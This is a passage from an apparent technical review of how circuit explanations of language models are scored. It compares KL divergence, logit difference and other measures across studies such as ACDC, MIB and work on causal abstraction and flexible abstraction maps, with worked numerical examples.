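The last column applies Pinsker's inequality to the KL figures because Conmy and colleagues do not report total variation. For the greater-than circuit, the 0.12 drop in the task score also means that the mean total variation is at least 0.06. The true value could therefore be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.20, so the circuit might pass or fail at a threshold of 0.1.

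The indirect object circuit recovers 79% of the network's mean logit difference, but the KL divergence between the two is 0.44 nats. If the two names were the only possible outputs and every prompt had the mean logit difference, the divergence would be only 0.008 nats. Nearly all of the 0.44 nats must therefore come from other words and from variation between prompts, neither of which affects the mean logit difference.

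The result also changes if the score counts changed answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) scores the same activation patches by how far they reduce the logit difference and by the share of predictions they flip. The average logit difference before patching is about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. A patch that lowered the difference to 0.5 on every sentence would reduce the average by 86% without flipping any predictions.

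### Which attention heads count as important

Zhang and Nanda come closest to isolating the effect of the score. They run a network on a corrupted prompt, replace one attention head's output with its output on the clean prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. They count a head as detected if its effect is more than two standard deviations from the mean effect across all heads.

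They compare the logit difference, the probability of the correct answer, and the KL divergence from the clean run's output distribution. The table shows their results for prompts corrupted by swapping words. Each head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, and a minus sign marks a head that lowers performance. The docstring results come from a four-layer network and the others from GPT-2 small.

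| Task and corrupted words | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, second mention of the giver | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 |
| Indirect object, first mention of each name | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, −10.7, −11.10 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Greater-than, start year | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, −10.7 |
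| Docstring, parameter name | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

Scoring by probability detects the fewest heads in every row, and it is especially poor at finding negative heads, which lower performance. Zhang and Nanda attribute this to probability's lower bound of zero. In the first row, the corrupted run gives the right name an average probability of 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowers it by 0.022 and is missed because the cut-off for detection is 0.027. When they replace all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability is only 0.0005, and scoring by probability misses both negative heads. Scoring by logit difference still detects them.

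KL divergence and logit difference agree completely only in the first row. In the second row, KL misses both negative heads, although the network and task are the same as in the first. The cut-off may contribute to this, because a few heads with very large effects increase the standard deviation and can leave smaller effects below the cut-off.

The effect of the score also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda add random noise to the second mention of the giver instead of swapping the name, the logit difference detects eight heads and KL detects six. KL misses heads 3.0, 8.10 and 9.9, and it adds head 0.10 as lowering performance, although earlier work found that this head helps.

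The score can also change which tokens appear most important. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They computed the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the total effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping words, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token appeared more important under probability and the middle tokens under logit difference.

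### Which circuits an automated search finds

A score can also determine what goes into a circuit. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the whole network and tries removing one connection (edge) at a time. It replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the score worsens by less than a threshold.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested how well ACDC separated the edges of hand-found circuits from other edges over a range of thresholds. In the table, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than random guessing. The task scores are the logit difference for the indirect object and docstring tasks, and the probability difference for the greater-than task.

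| Task | KL, corrupted values | Task score, corrupted values | KL, zeros instead of corrupted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

Replacing KL with the task score makes ACDC much worse on two tasks and hardly affects the third. On the indirect object task, ACDC is the best of three search methods when all use KL, but the worst when they use the logit difference, scoring 0.589 compared with 0.836 for a method that ranks components by their gradients.

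However, this comparison changes the goal as well as the measure. KL rewards matching the network's output, whereas the task score rewards performing the task as well as possible, even if the circuit outperforms the network. Some of the indirect object circuits found with the task score had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the network.

Conmy and colleagues also considered matching the network's logit difference instead of maximising it, but found this unstable. In one run, the shrinking circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, sometimes above the target and sometimes below it. Whether removing a component brought the circuit closer to the target depended on which side of the target the circuit was then on.

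The difference between matching and maximising matters most for heads that lower performance. Suppose removing such a head raises the right answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.95, with one wrong answer taking the rest. The logit difference rises from 2.20 to 2.94, which counts as an improvement when maximising. When matching, the change counts as a small error, with a KL divergence of 0.021 nats.

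Conmy and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their searches with the logit difference never recovered the negative heads in the indirect object circuit. With KL and a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all in the hand-found circuit but none negative. Lowering the threshold to about 0.004 recovered the negative heads, but the resulting circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that the original study had not reported.

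The two scores can agree much better on whole circuits. Conmy and colleagues scored five docstring circuits with both KL and logit difference, using the same kind of replacement values.

| Circuit | Edges | KL, nats | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| KL search, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Logit difference search, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
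| Eight hand-picked heads with all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-found circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| KL search, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The five circuits rank in the same order under both scores, so any KL threshold has a logit difference threshold that accepts the same circuits. But the two scores can disagree if the thresholds don't match. For example, a KL limit of 1 nat would accept the eight hand-picked heads, while requiring the right answer to have the higher logit on average would reject them.

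The hand-found circuit does poorly, even though the previous test scored ACDC by its agreement with that circuit. Overlap with a published circuit therefore cannot replace a comparison with the network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports a more extreme case from the indirect object task, in which a circuit with at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components recovered none of the network's performance.

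Hanna and colleagues study faster searches that use gradients to estimate the effect of removing an edge without actually removing it. The basic method, edge attribution patching, cannot use KL divergence because it takes the gradient on the unmodified network, where KL divergence is at its minimum of 0. The gradient there is also 0, so every edge would get a score of 0. The logit difference generally has a nonzero gradient at that point, so the method can use it. Their improved method averages gradients over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, which makes KL divergence usable.

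They tested these methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They searched with either KL or the task score, but always judged the finished circuits by the task score, scaled so that 1 is the network's own score and 0 is its score on corrupted inputs. On the indirect object task, when the searches used the logit difference, circuits based on actual patching scored above 0.8, while those based on gradients levelled off at about 0.6. This gap did not appear when the searches used KL.

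Another task asks for the category a word belongs to, such as "gems" for "diamonds". On this task, the improved method with KL found a 2,000-edge circuit that fully matched the network's task score. Neither of the searches based on actual patching found a circuit that did. Hanna and colleagues warn that the circuit may have succeeded by leaving out important heads that lower performance. A circuit can score 1 while omitting helpful and harmful components whose effects cancel, so a score of 1 does not prove that the circuit contains the whole mechanism.

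### Effects of the ablation and the prompts

In the ACDC results, using zeros instead of corrupted values lowered the indirect object figure from 0.869 to 0.539, slightly more than changing the score did. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) study this kind of change in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, mostly keeping the original researchers' score and varying the ablation, the procedure for disabling everything outside the circuit.

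The original study of the indirect object circuit reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the network's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that this figure changes with how they disable parts of the network, even when the divergence stays the same. It rises if they disable individual edges instead of whole components. It falls if they use values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages over many, or if they disable components at every word position. The version closest to the original explanation disables edges at specific positions, and its median recovery is well over 100%.

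They also show that the order of averaging matters. Suppose a network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and a circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the network's gives a recovery of 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives recoveries of 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. In the real data, some prompts had recoveries of tens of thousands of percent.

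The ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates the proportion of preceding letters that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each letter. Setting this edge to zero destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so the edge can be left out. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same ablation used in the searches, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

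Their results for a circuit that recalls athletes' sports in the language model Pythia-2.8B show a similar effect. With three possible sports, guessing is right a third of the time, and disabling the whole network with average values gives about the same accuracy. Disabling it with values from a prompt about another athlete gives 0%, because those values always point to a different sport. An accuracy of 20% would therefore be below the baseline for average values but above the baseline for values from another prompt.

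None of these studies compares KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance, total variation and Wasserstein distance on the same circuits, with the same prompts and ablation. Zhang and Nanda isolate the choice between KL, probability and logit difference, but only for single heads. Conmy and colleagues compare KL and logit difference for whole circuits, but only on the docstring task. Total variation and KL can rank explanations in opposite orders, as the arithmetic proves, but these experiments do not show how often this happens for real circuits. An evaluator could find out with little extra compute, since each run already produces the full output distribution that all four measures need.

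### How researchers score circuits now

The logit difference is still the usual choice. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for circuit-finding methods with four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(network) − m(empty circuit)),

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the network with every component disabled. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it has the same logit difference as the network. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of m is perfect.

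The benchmark combines the faithfulness, f, of circuits of different sizes in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the share of edges in the circuit grows, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and lower is better. If one method's circuits all have a faithfulness of 1.4 and another's all have 0.9, CPR ranks the first method higher and CMD ranks the second higher. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining the full algorithm.

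Of the two scores, CMD comes closer to testing an explanation, but it has the same limits as the logit difference. The circuit and network can differ in predicting the correct answer even when CMD is 0, which the shared task's report describes as no difference. In the earlier example with equal logit differences, f is 1, but the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and the circuit gives it 0.76.

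CMD also depends mostly on large circuits. Mueller and colleagues approximate the area from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. In their formula, sizes of 20% and above get 85% of the weight, and sizes up to 2% get only 3.4%. A method that recovers nothing with up to 2% of the edges, but everything from 5% up, gets a CMD of 0.034. A method that is exact up to 10%, but has a faithfulness of 0.9 at 20% and 50%, gets a worse score of 0.06. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand might well prefer the second method. Hanna and colleagues, for example, aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges.

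*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components that lower performance. Suppose a network's helpful components contribute 5 to the logit difference and one harmful head contributes −1, for a total of 4. A circuit that contains only helpful components worth 4 has a faithfulness of 1. Adding the harmful head lowers this to 0.75, even though the circuit now includes more of the mechanism. The objection therefore holds for incomplete circuits. If the circuit already has all the helpful components, adding the harmful head corrects its faithfulness from 1.25 to 1.

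Capping the score can hide this kind of error. Asiaee's method for certifying a score requires values between 0 and 1, so Asiaee caps recovery at 1. Recoveries of 0.5 and 1.5 then average 0.75 instead of 1. This prevents overshoots from cancelling shortfalls, but a circuit that always overshoots gets a perfect score.

Recent work mostly continues these practices. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare methods on Llama 3.1. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the gap in logit difference between clean and corrupted prompts the "canonical" statistic for analyses like the indirect object study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes the logit difference as generally recommended, but notes that different combinations of corruption method and score detect different sets of indirect object heads, all of them incomplete.

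Researchers who have tried both kinds of score have found that they broadly agree. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a search method that, when circuits have few edges, finds better indirect object circuits than ACDC and edge attribution patching do, as measured by both logit difference and KL. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports only logit and probability differences, but its experiments with KL led to the same qualitative conclusions. These findings and the docstring results suggest that the choice between KL and logit difference often matters little for comparing whole circuits or search methods. It matters more for deciding whether a particular component belongs in a circuit, especially if that component lowers performance.

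*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* left KL out of its main results because some KL divergences were infinite for the small model Pythia-160M. This happened because computers round very small softmax probabilities to 0, although in theory they are never exactly 0. Calculating log probabilities directly from the logits normally avoids this problem.

The rounding errors that Amos studied in very small KL divergences also affect circuit scores. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found errors in 19% to 59% of the circuit edge scores they checked in GPT-2 models. These errors arise because KL shrinks with the square of a small change in the logits. If there are two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 0.9, an edge that shifts the logit difference by 0.1 causes a KL divergence of about 0.00045 nats,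 but an edge that shifts it by 0.001 causes only 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats, which is small enough for rounding to distort. Such errors can decide whether a weak edge passes a very low threshold, but they have little effect on the strongest edges.

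## Which wrong explanations pass under every divergence?

KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance, total variation and Wasserstein distance are all zero when two distributions are equal. If a wrong explanation gives the same distribution as the network in every comparison the evaluator makes, it gets a perfect score under all four, whether the evaluator averages the errors or takes the worst one. This can happen when the evaluator merges outputs, ignores internal variables, leaves the omitted parts of the network undisturbed, or allows a very flexible abstraction map.

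### Merging outputs until the error disappears

Suppose a network completes a sentence with "Mary" with probability 0.6, "John" with 0.1 and other words with 0.3. An explanation assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The total variation is 0.3, and the KL divergence from network to explanation is 0.277 nats. If the evaluator records only whether the next word is one of the two names, the network and the explanation both give 0.7 and 0.3, so every divergence is zero even though the explanation favours the wrong name.

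Merging outputs can never increase KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance or total variation, by the data-processing inequality. A score can therefore improve just because the evaluator merged outputs. Discarding outputs and rescaling the rest can instead make the score worse. In the earlier example of a circuit that swaps two names with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, the total variation is 0.0009 over the whole vocabulary, but 0.82 if the evaluator keeps only the two names and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

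Merging everything leaves a model with one variable with one possible value. Every state of the network translates to that value, so both routes around the square give it with probability 1. Zennaro and colleagues point out that this empty model has a consistency error of zero. In their example, a detailed model runs from smoking to tar to lung cancer, and a simplified one runs from smoking to health. The simplified model has an error of 0.385 (Jensen-Shannon distance with natural logarithms), so minimising the error would select the empty model.

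Their reply is a second measure, interventional information loss, which makes the comparison in the low-level model's outputs:

information loss = D( L under i, τ⁺(H under ω(i)) ).

Here τ⁺ reverses the translation using the even spread described earlier. Information loss is never lower than the consistency error, because translating both distributions upwards turns the comparison for information loss into the one for consistency error, and translation cannot increase the Jensen-Shannon distance.

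The empty model no longer gets a perfect score, but a bad enough explanation can still score worse. When an intervention stops people from smoking, the detailed model gives lung cancer a probability of 0.1. Reversing the empty model's translation gives 0.5 under every intervention, including this one, so the distance is 0.319. The simplified health model predicts 0.6 for the same intervention, so its information loss is higher, at 0.385.

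Zennaro and colleagues also show what a low consistency error can miss. They simplified their larger lung cancer model by combining coughing and fatigue into one binary health variable. They selected one version of the simplified model and its translation by consistency error and another by information loss, then used each version in place of part of the detailed model to predict car accidents.

| Probability of a car accident | No smoking | Smoking |
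|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 0.679 | 0.766 |
| Version selected by consistency error | 0.256 | 0.341 |
| Version selected by information loss | 0.427 | 0.680 |

The version selected by consistency error predicted the health variable almost perfectly, with probabilities of 0.600 and 0.797 against translated values of 0.607 and 0.797. But its predictions for car accidents were off by more than 0.4, because the health variable had lost details that accidents depend on. The version selected by information loss was worse at predicting health, with errors of 0.085 and 0.118, but much better at predicting accidents.

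Information loss also penalises deliberate simplification. Suppose a network outputs "cat" with probability 0.9 and "kitten" with 0.1, and an explanation correctly predicts that the output will be one of the two. Its consistency error is zero, but its information loss, measured by total variation, is 0.4 because spreading the probability evenly gives each word 0.5. Information loss suits someone who wants to replace part of a network with the explanation, but it is too strict for someone who only needs the category.

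### The right output from the wrong variable

An explanation can also predict every output correctly but be wrong about how the system produces it. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, a system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The explanation instead has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3 for every input.

Setting m to 6 in both models exposes the error, because the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. An interchange intervention doesn't expose it. If the evaluator copies m from a run with input x′, the system's m becomes 2x′ and the explanation's becomes 3x′, but both output 2x′ + 3. The evaluator can make this swap without stating which value of m in the system corresponds to which value in the explanation. If the abstraction map multiplied m by 1.5, the explanation would be correct. An evaluator who wants to test a claim about m therefore has to fix the map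 first, then either set m directly or compare its values.

This is one of six controlled failures that Méloux and colleagues built, in which the wrong explanation matches the system on ordinary inputs. They counted a failure as detected if the scores for the correct and wrong cases differed significantly over 100 runs. The last two columns give results for their own score, the causal abstraction error (CAE), with and without a test that disturbs omitted components.

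| Failure | System | Wrong explanation | Interchange accuracy | CAE without test | CAE with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | omitted resource r multiplies the number of prey by 1 + γr | r has no effect | missed | missed | detected |
| Backup path | y = m OR (a XOR b) | y = m | missed | missed | detected |
| Wrong intermediate variable | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | missed | detected | detected |
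| False mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | detected | detected | detected |
| Unreachable value | output is on if m is 2 or 3 | output is on if m is 1, 2 or 3 | detected | detected | detected |
| Wrong causal direction | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2 | missed | detected | detected |

Two of the results for interchange accuracy are surprising. Interchanges should expose the error in the last row, because copying m from another input changes the system's output but not the explanation's. They should miss the error in the earlier unreachable-value example, because values from real inputs never expose it. These results may depend on how the implementation chooses its source runs. The miss on the wrong intermediate variable is more certain because it follows from the algebra.

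### Disturbing what the explanation leaves out

A circuit explanation implies that most of the network doesn't matter for the task. An evaluator who intervenes only on the circuit's own variables never tests this. Méloux and colleagues add the omitted components to the intervention targets. When the sampling procedure selects them, it overwrites their values with random ones. The explanation predicts that the output won't change, so any change counts as an error.

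This is why the test changes the result in the table's first two rows. The resource r stays at 0 unless someone disturbs it, so without the test the prey population is multiplied by 1 and the explanation looks perfect, with a score near 0. With the test, the score is near 1. In the second row, a and b both stay at 0, so the backup path is inactive. If the evaluator draws a and b at random, they differ half the time, and the output then changes whenever m is 0. With m equally likely to be 0 or 1, a quarter of these trials expose the error, but none would if the evaluator always gave a and b the same value.

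Disturbing omitted components can also worsen a correct explanation's score. In the fifth row, random values in the omitted variables sometimes pushed the system into the region that ordinary inputs never reach, which raised the correct explanation's error and made the wrong one harder to distinguish from it. The same could happen in a trained network. Replacing omitted values with ones from other inputs, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso do, reduces this risk.

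### What the benchmark tested

The six failures accompany a benchmark of ten systems, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, the MOS 6502 processor and a small compiled transformer. Each system has an accepted explanation and deliberately corrupted versions of it. Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty measures, which compare outputs, sensitivity to inputs, information in internal states, or responses to interventions. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and required at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a wrong one. They report that only the CAE, which includes a test for omitted components, passed every test.

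KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence were among the measures that did worse, but this is not evidence against using them to score circuits. The benchmark applied them only to interventions on the systems' inputs, so they could not detect errors that appear when someone changes an internal variable. The CAE can use any divergence. Méloux and colleagues mention mean squared error as an example for deterministic systems, but they do not specify which measure their CAE experiments used or report any experiment that varies it. Their results are strong evidence that the choice of interventions matters, but they do not show which divergence to use.

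The two controlled failures are the main evidence for disturbing omitted components. Most of the ten systems have nothing to disturb, because every component either belongs to a variable of the explanation or is labelled "internal", which exempts it from the test. The paper lists the logic circuit and the gene network as the only exceptions, but its detailed description of the logic circuit also leaves nothing to disturb. Someone could also misuse the exemption to protect a doubtful explanation by labelling an inconvenient component internal.

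### A map that can fit any explanation

Méloux and colleagues built their abstraction maps by hand from systems they already understood. Interpretability researchers usually have to search for a map, and a flexible enough search can make a wrong explanation fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five conditions, a suitable map exists between a network and any algorithm for its task.

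The AND network gives a small example. Suppose someone claims that it first computes V, which is True when the two inputs differ, and then outputs True if the first input is True and V is False. The formula gives the right answer on all four inputs, but neither neuron computes V. Now re-encode the neurons' values as two new coordinates, c₁ and c₂:

| Input | h₁, h₂ | c₁ (stands for V) | c₂ (first input) |
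|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | 0.5, 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| (True, False) | 0.45, 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| (False, True) | 0.05, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (False, False) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

To intervene on V, the evaluator encodes the neurons' values, changes c₁, decodes the result and runs the rest of the network. Setting c₁ to 1 on the input (True, True) gives the code (1, 1), which decodes to the neuron values for (True, False). The network then outputs False, as the explanation predicts. Every code decodes to the values for some real input, so all 16 interchanges match. If the explanation also includes the network's softmax probability for each code, such as 0.512 for (0, 1), the output distributions are identical. All four divergences are then zero, even though only the re-encoding, not the network, computes V.

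The theorem extends this idea to networks with many layers. Its conditions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a compatible order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
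- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

An invertible re-encoding of each layer then exists that makes the network's most probable output match the algorithm's on every interchange intervention, though the full output distributions may differ. Because a layer's activations identify the input, the re-encoding can compute each of the algorithm's variables and store it in a separate coordinate, with the remaining information in the spare coordinates. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, so the decoder can map that combination to activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting because it requires complete knowledge of the network and the interventions.

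Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. They compared linear maps with flexible ones (small invertible neural networks). In one task, the network decides whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that the vectors match in both pairs or differ in both. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for two proposed algorithms fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find earlier. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible maps, and a flexible map also reached over 80% on a network with random weights. A third algorithm stayed near 50% with every map, which they attribute to the flexible map being too small.

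The results on the indirect object task are more extreme. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, although such models cannot do the task. These models violate the theorem's last condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once training had finished.

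### Restricting the map

The strictest remedy is to give each variable in the explanation its own neurons and forbid any mixing, but this rejects explanations that should pass. The original AND explanation matches only 26 of 32 interchanges when each variable has its own neuron, but it matches all 32 when a linear re-encoding recovers the two inputs from h₁ and h₂.

Allowing only linear maps is a common compromise. It works well on this example because no linear re-encoding makes the explanation based on V match every interchange. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes do not, such as a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle. In such cases, a test limited to linear maps could reject a correct explanation. Linear maps also sometimes gave an interchange accuracy above the network's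 own accuracy, which shows that they can do part of the task themselves.

Another option is to allow any map but penalise complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise or how long a description it needs, but never agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to make that trade-off for abstraction maps either.

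Testing the map on new data catches some overfitting. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible map's interchange accuracy on the indirect object task was low. But flexible maps generalised to new examples of the same kind, even for random networks, so the test data has to differ from the training data in a way that matters to the explanation. An evaluator can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If both networks score 100%, as they can on the indirect object task, the score is not evidence of what the network learned.

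Méloux and colleagues recommend assigning each component to at most one variable, disturbing omitted components and intervening on several variables at once, but they acknowledge that a contrived map can still pass. In the AND example, c₂ carries the first input but does not belong to V, so disturbing it as an omitted component would show that the explanation is wrong. The explanation's author could then add a variable that copies the first input and assign c₂ to it. Every swap of either variable, or of both, would then match, and all four divergences would return to zero.
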